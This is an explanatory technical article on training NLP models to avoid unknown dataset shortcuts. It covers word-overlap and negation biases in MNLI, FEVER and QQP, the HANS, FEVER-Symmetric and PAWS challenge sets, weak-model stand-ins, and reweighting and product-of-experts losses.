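# Debiasing natural language models when the shortcut is unknown

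## The problem, the data sets and the usual remedy

Debiasing, in natural language processing, means training a model not to rely on patterns that predict the right answer in its training data but not in general. These statistical biases can involve gender or ethnicity, but most work on language understanding deals with more mundane ones, such as a link between the word "not" and a particular answer. The best-known methods require a person to specify the pattern before training starts. From about 2020, researchers also built methods that use a deliberately weak model to find the pattern instead.

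Debiasing methods are usually tested on natural language inference (NLI). Given one sentence, the premise, a model has to decide whether another, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives an example with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", for which the correct label is entailment. A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The two methods give different answers if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", because the hypothesis no longer follows but all its words still occur in the premise.

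A model can also use single words as shortcuts. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) give the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, paired with the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The label is contradiction, and "not" is enough to guess it. This shortcut exists because crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label, and negating something was a quick way to write the contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It still got 53.9% right on the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), where always giving the most common label gets 35.4%.

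Word overlap and negation are both shortcuts: features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. Papers also call them dataset biases or spurious correlations. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, make the definition exact. Split an input x into a part g(x), whose relation to the label y is the same everywhere, and a part b(x), which happens to predict y in the training distribution P. The test distribution Q contains the features b(x) as often as P does, so p(b(x)) = q(b(x)), but it ties them to the labels differently:

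p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x))

The word "not" is a sign of contradiction in the data set, but it isn't in other text. A model that relies on it will label "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats" as a contradiction.

A training example is shortcut-solvable if the shortcut alone is enough to predict its label. A counterexample is one for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label, as with the judge and the actor after they change places. Counterexamples are rare. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 cases that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. For negation, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses an MNLI training split of 206,175 examples, of which 1,521 combine the label entailment with "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A model could get all 1,521 wrong and lose less than one percentage point of training accuracy. Some shortcuts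 have no counterexamples in the training data. In the NLI data that *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) analyses, every example containing "nobody is" is a contradiction, so training never penalises a model for predicting contradiction from that phrase.

In-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data collected in the same way as the training data, doesn't reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut, because both sets of data contain the same shortcuts. Researchers therefore build challenge sets, which are test sets designed so that a model relying on one particular shortcut fails. Three pairings of training set and challenge set recur in the literature. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) uses them, and *DBR* (2025) uses the same three tasks.

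### Three training sets and their challenge sets

MNLI has 392,702 training pairs from several genres of text. Its development data consist of 9,815 pairs from the same genres as the training data ("matched") and 9,832 from other genres ("mismatched"). The challenge set is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues built to test for the overlap shortcut. They distinguish three versions of the shortcut, each narrower than the last. In the broadest, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The second requires those words to be an unbroken run in the premise, and the third requires them to be a complete grammatical unit of it. Under the third version, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

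For each version of the rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them counterexamples. A model that always follows the rule answers "entailment" every time and scores 50%, with every example right in one half and every example wrong in the other. Random guessing also scores 50%, because HANS merges neutral and contradiction into a single "non-entailment" label. Overall accuracy therefore does not show whether a model is following the rule or guessing, so the two halves have to be scored separately. McCoy and colleagues did this for four models they had trained on MNLI, including BERT, Google's pretrained language model and the main model in most of this literature. All four were close to perfect on the half where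 the rule holds and mostly under 10% on the other, as one would expect of models that follow the rule.

HANS does not test whether a model relies on negation words. For shortcuts inside the hypothesis, Gururangan and colleagues released a "hard" portion of the MNLI test data, containing only the pairs their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

FEVER is a data set for fact verification. A model receives a claim and a piece of evidence from Wikipedia and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. *DBR* gives 242,911 training samples, while *ProoFVer* (2021) gives 145,449 training claims, presumably because one claim can have several pieces of evidence. The shortcut is to predict the label from the claim alone. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on claims without evidence and reached 61.7% accuracy,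 against 33.3% for a majority baseline. Annotators had written false claims by altering existing ones, often by adding a negation. As a result, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training set and 87% of those of "refused to" are in claims labelled "refutes".

Schuster and colleagues built their challenge set, FEVER-Symmetric, to cancel these clues. They took 239 claim–evidence pairs and wrote a partner for each, with the same label but a contrary fact. For example, one original pair describes Tim Roth as an English actor in both the claim and the evidence, and its partner describes him as an American actor in both. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, two supported and two refuted, for a total of 956. Every claim appears once with each label, so a model that reads only the claim cannot exceed 50% accuracy. A later release has 1,420 pairs, 708 for development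 and 712 for testing, so a FEVER-Symmetric score is hard to interpret without knowing which release was used.

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains some 400,000 pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, and Utama and colleagues train on 362,000 of them. The task is paraphrase identification, which means deciding whether two questions have the same meaning ("duplicate"). Word overlap is again the shortcut. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found in *PAWS* that about 1,000 QQP pairs use exactly the same words in both questions, and only 20% of those pairs are not paraphrases. But phrases with the same words can differ in meaning, as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" do.

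PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) contains many such pairs. Zhang and colleagues had a program swap words within a sentence and keep the result only if a language model scored it as fluent enough. Human raters then corrected or rejected the bad sentences, and five people judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. PAWS has 108,463 pairs, but models trained on QQP are usually tested only on the part made from Quora questions, which has 12,665 pairs and a development set of 677. Paraphrases make up 31.3% of this part. A model that answers "duplicate" whenever the words match would score about 31%, well below chance, while a model that always answers "non-duplicate" would score about 69%. Results are therefore easier to trust when a paper gives separate scores for the two labels.

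The overlap shortcut is also much stronger in QQP than in MNLI. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, trained a classifier on overlap features only, and it solved almost 80% of the QQP training examples. It gave the right label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with only 12% for the same kind of classifier in MNLI. Any method that gives less weight to examples the shortcut can solve will therefore leave a model far less to learn from in QQP.

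### When someone can name the shortcut

Shortcuts are hard to remove by cleaning the data. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word survives mostly in neutral and entailed pairs and becomes a shortcut to those labels instead. Deleting the words themselves can leave a sentence without its meaning. Schuster and colleagues considered building a large symmetric set for training but judged it too expensive.

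Known-shortcut debiasing changes the training and leaves the data alone. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, start with a model that sees only the named feature. For the overlap shortcut, they use a small linear classifier with five inputs: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words occur there, what percentage of them do, and the average and maximum of a distance between the word vectors of the two sentences. For FEVER, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) uses a classifier that reads the claim but not the evidence. The examples such a model gets right with confidence can probably be solved using the shortcut. The main model then trains on the whole data set with a loss that reduces the influence of those examples, and it is used without the first model at test time. He, Zha and Wang independently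 proposed much the same scheme in the same year.

The usual remedy requires someone to have found the shortcut first. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, call that search costly, slow and error-prone, and add that it may require private details of how the annotators worked. QQP dates from 2017 and PAWS from 2019, so for about two years people could train on QQP without PAWS to expose the shortcut. Word statistics can help find shortcuts, but they can also mislead. Gururangan and colleagues found "nobody" and "no" in the NLI data by ranking words on pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than chance would produce. *UNMASK* (2026) applies the same measure to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, where the known shortcut is the mention of particular identity groups.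 The top ten words are all insults, which a toxicity classifier ought to use, and none of them points to any of the eight identity categories. The automatic search in *UNMASK* recovered six of the eight, so shortcuts are getting easier to find, though the search still misses some.

Correcting for one named shortcut also leaves the others in place. He and colleagues concede that the features a researcher picks may not capture all the bias in a data set. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues add that a model which learns less from the shortcut-solvable examples may "become biased in some other ways". This could happen with MNLI, where 133 of the 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could handle these pairs by learning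 another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation. If a method steers the main model towards counterexamples to word overlap, a negation rule could solve about half of them.

### What "unknown" means

Unknown-shortcut debiasing does away with the hand-built model. Utama and colleagues, in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, call a shortcut unknown when the information about its features is too imprecise for existing methods to identify the examples that can be solved with it. In practice, a shortcut counts as unknown if it isn't described to the training procedure, even when researchers know about it, as they do with word overlap in MNLI. Utama and colleagues acknowledge that they simulate ignorance in this way, and they use HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS only for scoring.

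Methods for unknown shortcuts are tested on known ones, and it is hard to see an alternative, since nobody can build a challenge set for a shortcut that hasn't been identified. A good result on HANS is evidence that a method can deal with the overlap shortcut without being given a description of it. It doesn't show that the method would also catch a shortcut nobody has noticed, and the shortcuts people have noticed may well be the easy ones.

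He et al. observe that someone who sees only the training distribution P cannot tell which features make up b(x), and that good performance on Q is impossible without additional information. Known-shortcut methods get this information from a person who knows the data. Unknown-shortcut methods instead assume that shortcuts are simple surface patterns, which a model with little capacity or little training will pick up before it learns anything better.

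On that assumption, Sanh and colleagues and Utama and colleagues, working in parallel in 2020, built the same two-step procedure, which much of the later work follows. First, one trains a weak model (small, shallow or undertrained) on the ordinary labels and treats the examples it solves with confidence as solvable by a shortcut. Then one trains the main model with a loss that reduces the influence of those examples, so that it learns mainly from the others. If the weak model has learned the overlap rule from MNLI, for example, it will confidently label both versions of the judge and actor example as entailment. The main model's training will then give much less weight to the original pair, which the weak model got right, than to the swapped pair, which it got wrong.

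## Building a weak model to stand in for the unknown shortcut

A full-size model trained on all the data makes a poor stand-in for the shortcut, because it also learns to solve many examples properly. BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, gets about 84% on MNLI. Researchers therefore deliberately weaken the stand-in. Utama and colleagues train a full-size model on very few examples, while Sanh and colleagues train a very small model on all of them. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) starts from the small model and adds a yes/no classifier for each label, to make the stand-in rely more heavily on the shortcut.

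### Giving a full-size model very little data

Large pretrained models tend to fit the surface form of text quickly when trained on a small data set. Utama and colleagues wanted to know whether they fit shortcuts first. They couldn't test this on ordinary data, because counterexamples differ from shortcut-solvable examples in other ways too. For example, a model might do badly on counterexamples to the overlap rule because their sentences are harder. So they planted an artificial shortcut in MNLI.

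In one experiment, 30% of the training examples had a digit added in front of the hypothesis: 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. For example, the hypothesis "Jobs never held onto an idea for long" is labeled contradiction, so 0 is the right digit and 1 is a wrong one. There were four versions of the training set, in which the digit was right in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the examples that had one. There were also two test sets with a digit on every example, always right in the first and always wrong in the second. Both contain the same kind of sentences, so any gap between the scores comes from the digit. A model that uses only the digit gets 100% on the first set and 0% on the second.

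BERT-base came close to doing exactly that. Utama and colleagues trained it on the whole of each version and tested it along the way. Within the first 10,000 training steps, accuracy rose to 100% on the test set with right digits and fell to almost 0% on the one with wrong digits. The more reliable the digit, the clearer the pattern. This happened although 70% of the training examples had no digit at all. With more training the model recovered, but not completely:

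| Digit right in training | Final accuracy, ordinary MNLI | Final accuracy, right digits | Final accuracy, wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.6 | 97.1 | 61.7 |
| 80% | 83.7 | 95.3 | 70.4 |
| 70% | 83.9 | 92.8 | 75.5 |
| 60% | 84.1 | 90.9 | 78.5 |

Accuracy on ordinary MNLI barely changes, so it would not have revealed the planted shortcut. The fully trained models also make poor stand-ins, since even the worst of them gets 61.7% right when the digit is wrong. The model comes closest to relying only on the shortcut early in training. However, a digit in a fixed position is about the easiest shortcut to learn, and word overlap could well take longer because it requires comparing two sentences.

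An obvious stand-in is a copy of the main model saved early in training, but Utama and colleagues found that such a copy's predictions are not confident enough. After one epoch (one pass through the training data) on 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a probability of around 0.4, when a blind guess among three labels gets 0.33. The copy may well favor the label that the shortcut suggests, but the correct label gets about 0.4 on a shortcut-solvable example and perhaps 0.3 on a counterexample, which is too small a difference to sort the examples by.

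Training on 2,000 examples for 3 epochs instead gave confident predictions. The total amount of training is similar, 6,000 example presentations against 5,000, but the model sees each example three times and can fit the small sample closely enough to push its probabilities towards 0 or 1. Two thousand examples are enough to learn a common surface pattern but too few to learn much about inference, so the model mostly applies the pattern to new examples, and does so confidently.

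For MNLI, Utama and colleagues train a fresh copy of pretrained BERT-base on 2,000 random training examples for 3 epochs, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They then freeze the model, run it on the rest of the training data and store the probabilities it gives to the three labels. The model should score only examples it has not trained on, because it may have memorised the labels of the 2,000, including those of counterexamples to the shortcut. For FEVER and QQP, they use 500 examples and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, training for 5 epochs on FEVER and 4 on QQP. They chose these numbers from the training data alone.

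A random draw of 2,000 examples could miss the shortcut, so Utama and colleagues trained ten such models with different random seeds. Nine reached 61–65% accuracy on the MNLI development set. To see what these nine had learned, the researchers split that set by whether a hand-built classifier got each example right, using one classifier that saw only word overlap and another that read only the hypothesis. The weak models scored 79–85% where the overlap classifier was right and 56–59% where it was wrong. For the hypothesis-only classifier, they scored 72–77% and 48–50%. One weak model can therefore pick up two natural shortcuts fairly reliably without being told about either. The tenth run learned nothing and stayed at 33%, a failure that is easy to spot and can be fixed by drawing another sample.

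Where the overlap rule fails, the weak models still get half or more of the examples right (the lower figure in each pair). A model that followed only that rule would get almost none of them right, and guessing would get about a third. Some of the weak models' accuracy here may come from other shortcuts, but some is probably real inference, so the stand-in will also be confident about examples that are simply easy.

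### How confident the stand-in should be

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the examples to which it gives a probability of 0.9. Utama and colleagues deliberately make their weak model over-confident. They choose settings under which more than 90% of its predictions have a probability above 0.9 while its accuracy stays between 60% and 70%. A calibrated model with predictions like that would be right at least 81% of the time.

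Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, argue that a weak model's over-confidence harms debiasing. They rebuilt the 2,000-example model, which got 63.2%, and confirmed that it was over-confident. In theory, most of the usual debiasing losses lead the main model to divide each label's probability in the training data by the weak model's probability for that label, then rescale the results to sum to one. Suppose there are two labels, and entailment has a probability of 0.8 in the training data and 0.95 under the weak model. Before rescaling, entailment gets 0.8/0.95 = 0.84 and the other label gets 0.2/0.05 = 4, so the main model picks the other label although the data favour entailment four to one. If the weak model had given entailment 0.7, the values would be 1.14 and 0.67, and the main model would pick entailment.

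Temperature scaling calibrates the weak model by dividing its raw scores by a single number fitted on labelled data, which softens the probabilities without changing the predicted labels. It cut the calibration error of the 2,000-example model from 7.41 to 3.07, and Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method, cut it to 1.45. With the Dirichlet-calibrated weak model, a main model trained by product of experts improved from 80.7% to 82.3% on MNLI and from 69.0% to 70.7% on HANS. The HANS gain is smaller than the spread between runs, and Xiong and colleagues selected models on the challenge set itself, so the in-distribution gain on MNLI is more convincing.

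This is consistent with the finding about early checkpoints. A stand-in that assigns every example a confidence of 0.4 cannot separate the examples, and one that assigns them all 0.95 makes the main model overcorrect. It therefore makes sense to train the stand-in to be confident and then calibrate it.

### Giving a very small model all the data

Sanh and colleagues train a small model on the full training set. They use the smallest of 24 compact BERTs that Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) pretrained and released with *Well-Read Students Learn Better*. It has 2 layers, 128 numbers to represent each word and 4.4 million parameters, compared with 12 layers, 768 numbers and 110.1 million parameters in BERT-base. Zhou and Bansal (2020) limit the model differently in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, using a bag-of-words submodel that ignores word order.

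Turc and colleagues wanted their small models to be as accurate as possible, and a moderate cut in size lowers accuracy only a little. Their 6-layer version, with 67.5 million parameters, still gets about 81% on MNLI. A stand-in for the shortcut therefore has to be drastically smaller than the main model.

Sanh and colleagues train the small model on the same data and with the same settings as the main model. They use all of MNLI for 3 epochs, in batches of 32, with a learning rate that rises to 3 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 2,000 steps and then falls steadily to zero. The small model reaches 67% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 84% for BERT-base. On FEVER, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, it reaches 69%, compared with 86%.

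It matters which examples the weak model gets wrong. Sanh and colleagues took the 1,000 MNLI training examples on which their small model was most confidently wrong and sorted them by hand. The model had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of these (43% of the total) had a negation in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment for 51%, and in most of these (also 43% of the total) the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. The other 3% were wrong predictions of neutral. In one example, the model predicted entailment although the premise describes New Kingston as a modern commercial centre with few attractions for visitors and the hypothesis says it has many.

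The 43% figure for negation is stronger evidence than the one for overlap, because a negation in the hypothesis is fairly distinctive, whereas many pairs of long sentences share five words whatever their label. Better evidence for overlap comes from HANS, where the small model got 99.8% right when the overlap rule held and 0.4% when it didn't. The 2,000-example model still got more than half right on MNLI pairs that the overlap classifier got wrong, though the two tests differ too much for a direct ranking. Sanh and colleagues also noticed, without looking for it, that the weak model often predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained words such as "dull" or "boring". This is a small example of how a weak model can help researchers find a shortcut that nobody had listed.

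They also ran a planted-digit test, on 20,000 MNLI examples that all contained a digit. When the digit matched the label in 90% of training examples, the small model's accuracy on the evaluation data fell to 0%. They describe the evaluation digits as random, but a random digit would match the label a third of the time, so the digits were presumably always wrong. Either way, the small model relied only on the digit. It still did so after full training, whereas the BERT-base of Utama and colleagues did so earlier in training and then came to rely on the digit less.

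### One yes/no classifier per label

A three-way classifier produces a raw score for each label, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jeon and colleagues argue that this is a poor way to train a stand-in, partly because lowering the probability of one label raises the others. If a neutral pair has no negation and little word overlap, the lack of negation counts against contradiction and the low overlap counts against entailment. The probability of neutral therefore rises, and the weak model becomes confident about a pair that no shortcut solves.

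Their other reason is that having several classes reduces overfitting, and a stand-in is supposed to overfit to the shortcut. They cite Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, which is weak support. Feldman and colleagues prove that an analyst who tries one classifier after another on the same test set needs more attempts to overfit it when there are more classes. Their result does not concern how a network fits its training data.

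The argument has to rest on learning curves that Jeon and colleagues measured themselves. From MNLI they took the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and counted the entailments as shortcut-solvable and the rest as counterexamples. From FEVER they took claims containing any of ten word pairs typical of refuted claims, and split them in the same way. They then tracked the average probability of the correct label for a model trained with the usual multi-class objective and one trained with a yes/no objective. The yes/no model learned the shortcut-solvable examples faster and ended with a higher probability on them. On the counterexamples, its probability started to rise later and rose less. Both differences bring it closer to what a stand-in should do. The check covers only one shortcut per data set, and both shortcuts were already known.

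Their design, which they call bias experts, takes four steps on MNLI:

1. Train the 4-million-parameter BERT on all the data with the ordinary three-way objective, as Sanh and colleagues do, and freeze it. For each training example, let r be the probability it gives to the correct label.
2. Make three yes/no data sets out of the original: contradiction or not, entailment or not, neutral or not. Each contains every training example.
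3. Train one more 4-million-parameter BERT on each, with a loss that uses r to weight the examples.
4. Run all three over the training data and pass their three scores through a softmax to get one set of probabilities per example.

The weights in step 3 are there because a yes/no classifier can do well by learning the wrong thing. The neutral classifier, for instance, could learn that overlap and negation both mean "not neutral". It would then answer "neutral" with confidence for any pair that has neither, which is the problem that the yes/no design should remove. Jeon and colleagues want each classifier to learn the shortcuts that point to its own label and to ignore those that point elsewhere. If f(x) is the classifier's raw score for an example x and σ turns that score into a probability between 0 and 1, the loss is

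−r^α · log σ(f(x)) for examples that have the classifier's label,

−(1 − r)^α · log(1 − σ(f(x))) for all other examples.

The exponent α sets how strongly r affects the weights, and at α = 0 all the weights are 1. On MNLI, α is 0.2. Suppose r is 0.9 where a shortcut gives the right label and 0.1 where it misleads. For the entailment classifier, an entailed pair with high word overlap then has a weight of 0.98, and an entailed pair with a misleading negation has a weight of 0.63. For pairs that are not entailed, the order is reversed. A contradiction that contains "never" has a weight of 0.63, so the classifier learns less from the negation shortcut, and a neutral pair with complete overlap has a weight of 0.98.

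That last weight works against the method, because a neutral pair with complete overlap teaches the entailment classifier that overlap does not mean entailment. Such pairs are rare in MNLI, which is presumably why the damage is small. A separate correction handles the imbalance between "yes" and "no" examples. If the three labels are equally common, each entailed pair counts four times as much as any other pair in the entailment classifier's loss, before the weights above are applied.

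The bias experts' probabilities are more extreme than those of the small model of Sanh and colleagues. For the premise "That's the only way to keep you from being punished" and the hypothesis "There's no way to keep you from being punished", the small model gives contradiction a probability of 65.4%, and the bias experts give it 86.2%. Across the MNLI training set, the bias experts on average give the correct label a higher probability than the small model does on shortcut-solvable examples, and a lower one on counterexamples. Jeon and colleagues did not measure calibration, so the warning from Xiong and colleagues may apply here too.

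They tested which parts of the design matter. The main model got 72.6% on HANS with the full design, 70.0% without the weights, 68.5% when three ordinary three-way classifiers replaced the yes/no ones, and 67.9% with neither the weights nor the yes/no classifiers. The 68.5% result shows that the gain doesn't come merely from having three models instead of one.

The evidence for the weights is weaker, at least on FEVER. With α at 0.01, an example with r = 0.1 has a weight of 0.977 and one with r = 0.9 a weight of 0.999, which is almost the same as no weighting. Yet accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric fell from 68.1% to 66.9% when Jeon and colleagues set α to 0. Such a small change in the loss is unlikely to explain a drop of more than a point, which is more likely due to variation between training runs.

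The idea of training a stand-in mainly on the examples that are already easy for it comes from Learning from Failure, an image-classification method. According to *EMO-Debias* (2025), a benchmark of gender debiasing for speech emotion recognition, the original stand-in has the same architecture as the main model, and only the loss makes it rely on the shortcut.

### Comparing the recipes

| On MNLI | Few examples | Small model | Yes/no classifiers |
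|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the stand-in | 110 million | 4.4 million | 4 models of 4.4 million |
| Labelled examples it trains on | 2,000 | 392,702 | 392,702 |
| Epochs | 3 | 3 | 3 per model |
| Trains on the examples it scores | no | yes | yes |

The few-example recipe probably doesn't use the least compute. Training takes only 6,000 example presentations, but BERT-base then has to score some 390,000 pairs. The small model runs about 52 times as fast as BERT-base, according to speeds that Turc and colleagues measured on Google's TPU chips. If training speeds up by the same factor, training the small model for three epochs on all of MNLI takes about as much compute as training BERT-base on 23,000 examples once. The yes/no design takes roughly four times that. All three use little compute compared with the main model, which trains on the full data for three epochs or more. The yes/no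 design needs a lot of compute only when there are many labels, because it needs a model for each. Topic classification can have 20 labels, and 20 classifiers of this size have 88 million parameters in total, close to BERT-base's count.

Each recipe also relies on the shortcut having certain properties. A model trained on a small random sample can only learn common shortcuts. A pattern that occurs in 1% of the training data will appear about 20 times in 2,000 examples, and one that occurs in 0.1% about twice, which is hardly enough to learn from. The small model sees the rarer pattern almost 400 times, but it works only if the shortcut takes little capacity to learn and the real task takes a lot. It also scores examples it has trained on, so if it has enough capacity to memorise some counterexamples, it will give them a high probability and they will be mistaken for examples the shortcut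 solves. The yes/no design has the same requirements, because its weights come from a small model's probabilities and cannot strengthen a shortcut that the small model has missed. It also works best when a shortcut points to one label, as negation and overlap do. QQP has only two labels, so there is no competition among several classes to remove, and only the weighting can help.

Whichever recipe is used, the weak model gives each training example a probability for every label, including the one marked correct. None of the recipes identifies the shortcut, although one can read through the weak model's confident mistakes, as Sanh and colleagues did, and look for what they have in common. An example with a low probability for the label marked correct isn't always a counterexample to the shortcut, because it may be mislabelled. Sanh and colleagues compared the 10,000 training examples that the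 weak model got most confidently wrong with an earlier map of MNLI, and found them in the region where other researchers had found many labelling mistakes.

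## Training the main model on what the weak model gets wrong

Utama and colleagues use the frozen weak model's probabilities in three existing losses from known-shortcut debiasing to train the main model: example reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization. These losses require only a probability for each label from the weak model, so the formulas are the same whether the probabilities come from a hand-built classifier or an undertrained BERT.

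In these formulas, p_k is the weak model's probability for label k and m_k is the main model's. Without an index, p is the weak model's probability for the correct label y. It is close to 1 when the weak model is confident and right, and close to 0 when it is confident and wrong. Pr stands for proportions in the training data. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log m_y for each example.

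### Weighting the examples

Example reweighting multiplies each example's loss by 1 − p:

loss = −(1 − p) · log m_y

Clark and colleagues used this weight as a simple baseline. They did not derive it, but justified it on the grounds that it makes the main model focus on examples the weak model gets wrong. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* generalises the weight to (1 − p)^γ under the name debiased focal loss. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives the weight above. All the paper's experiments use γ = 2.

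Another option, which does have a derivation, is to weight each example by 1/Pr(y | b), where b is the shortcut feature. Suppose that 1,000 training pairs have a negation in the hypothesis, of which 900 are contradictions, 50 are entailments and 50 are neutral. The contradictions get a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11 each and the other pairs 1/0.05 = 20 each. Every label then has a total weight of 1,000, so the negation no longer favours any of them. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give the general argument in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*. One can think of each training example as produced by drawing a shortcut feature and then drawing a label with probability Pr(y | b). Dividing by Pr(y | b) cancels the second step, which introduces the correlation. When the shortcut is unknown, Pr(y | b) isn't available, so they use the weak model's p instead.

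Statisticians use the same weight in inverse propensity weighting, which estimates a treatment's effect when another factor influenced who received it. In Do and colleagues' version, the treatment is the real content of the input and the other factor is the shortcut. The argument requires every kind of content to occur with every value of the shortcut, and text data can violate this. If every example with "nobody is" is a contradiction, they all get a weight of 1/1 = 1, and the main model learns the shortcut from them as it would in ordinary training. The weight 1 − p would be 0 for these examples, so they would not affect the main model's training.

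The weight 1/p corrects more accurately where there are counterexamples. The table shows how the total weight divides among the labels for 1,000 examples that share a shortcut feature, assuming the weak model's probabilities match the true proportions.

| Examples per label | Share of weight, ordinary training | Share with 1 − p | Share with 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900, 50, 50 | 90%, 5%, 5% | 49%, 26%, 26% | 33% each |
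| 30, 485, 485 | 3%, 48.5%, 48.5% | 6%, 47%, 47% | 33% each |
| 900, 100 | 90%, 10% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

With two labels, as in QQP, 1 − p balances the labels exactly, because it equals the weak model's probability for the other label. With three labels, the one that the shortcut points to keeps about half of the weight. The second row is for a shortcut that rules a label out, where 1 − p changes almost nothing. Clark and colleagues built this case by adding to MNLI hypotheses a digit that matched the label only 3% of the time. The weak model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so nearly all the weights were similar and reweighting did poorly.

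By the same arithmetic, γ = 2 appears to overshoot, since it would give the contradictions in the first row 9% of the weight and each of the other labels 45%. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* nevertheless reports good results with γ = 2, so these shares are only a rough guide to what a trained network does.

The weight 1/p has no upper limit, so an example with p = 0.001 counts a thousand times as much as one with p = 1. This is a problem because some of the weak model's most confident mistakes are mislabeled examples. Very small values of p are common when the weak model is over-confident, like that of Utama and colleagues. Do and colleagues therefore cap 1/p and rescale the weights so that the largest is 10. The weight 1 − p never exceeds 1, which makes it cruder but safer.

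They tested the method on images, including a data set of handwritten digits in which colour revealed the digit in all but 0.5% of the training examples. Their weighting raised test accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%. That shortcut is artificial, like the digits inserted into MNLI, so the result is weak evidence of how 1/p would perform on text.

### Product of experts

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

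e_k = p_k · m_k / Σ_j p_j · m_j

loss = −log e_y

Training updates only the main model, which predicts with m alone at test time. He et al. get the same loss by adding the two models' raw scores, which amounts to multiplying their probabilities. They describe the main model as fitting the residual, or what the weak model leaves unexplained.

The justification is an assumption about the data, namely that the shortcut feature b and the remaining evidence g are independent given the label. Among contradictions, for example, knowing that the hypothesis contains "not" would then tell one nothing about the rest of the pair. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, derive the product as follows, where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label":

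1. By Bayes' rule, Pr(y | b, g) ∝ Pr(b, g | y) · Pr(y).
2. By the independence assumption, this equals Pr(b | y) · Pr(g | y) · Pr(y).
3. Bayes' rule turns Pr(b | y) into Pr(y | b) / Pr(y), up to a factor that doesn't depend on the label, and does the same for g. The expression becomes [Pr(y | b) / Pr(y)] · [Pr(y | g) / Pr(y)] · Pr(y).
4. Cancelling one Pr(y) leaves Pr(y | b, g) ∝ Pr(y | b) · Pr(y | g) / Pr(y).

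The left side is what any classifier learns from the training data. The goal is Pr(y | g), a prediction from the evidence without the shortcut. A model can't be trained on g directly, because nobody can produce a version of the text without the shortcut. But if the weak model supplies Pr(y | b) and the product has to match the training data, the main model has to learn the rest.

The formula also divides by the class prior Pr(y), which is how common each label is. The predictions from the shortcut and from the remaining evidence each already reflect the prior, so multiplying them counts it twice. Suppose 80% of examples have label A and 20% have label B, and neither b nor g gives any information about a particular example beyond the prior. Both then assign 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B. Multiplying them and normalizing gives A a probability of 0.94, while dividing by the prior before normalizing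 gives 0.8.

The loss given above leaves the division out. Clark and colleagues justified this in 2019 partly by noting that MNLI's three labels are about equally common, so Pr(y) is about the same for each and dividing by it makes little difference. If the labels are unbalanced, the main model learns to compensate for the missing division. In the 80/20 example, the weak model already accounts for the whole prior, so the main model learns to give each label a probability of 0.5, and it still does so at test time. In 2020, Clark and colleagues included the prior as a separate factor, both in training and when the main model predicts alone.

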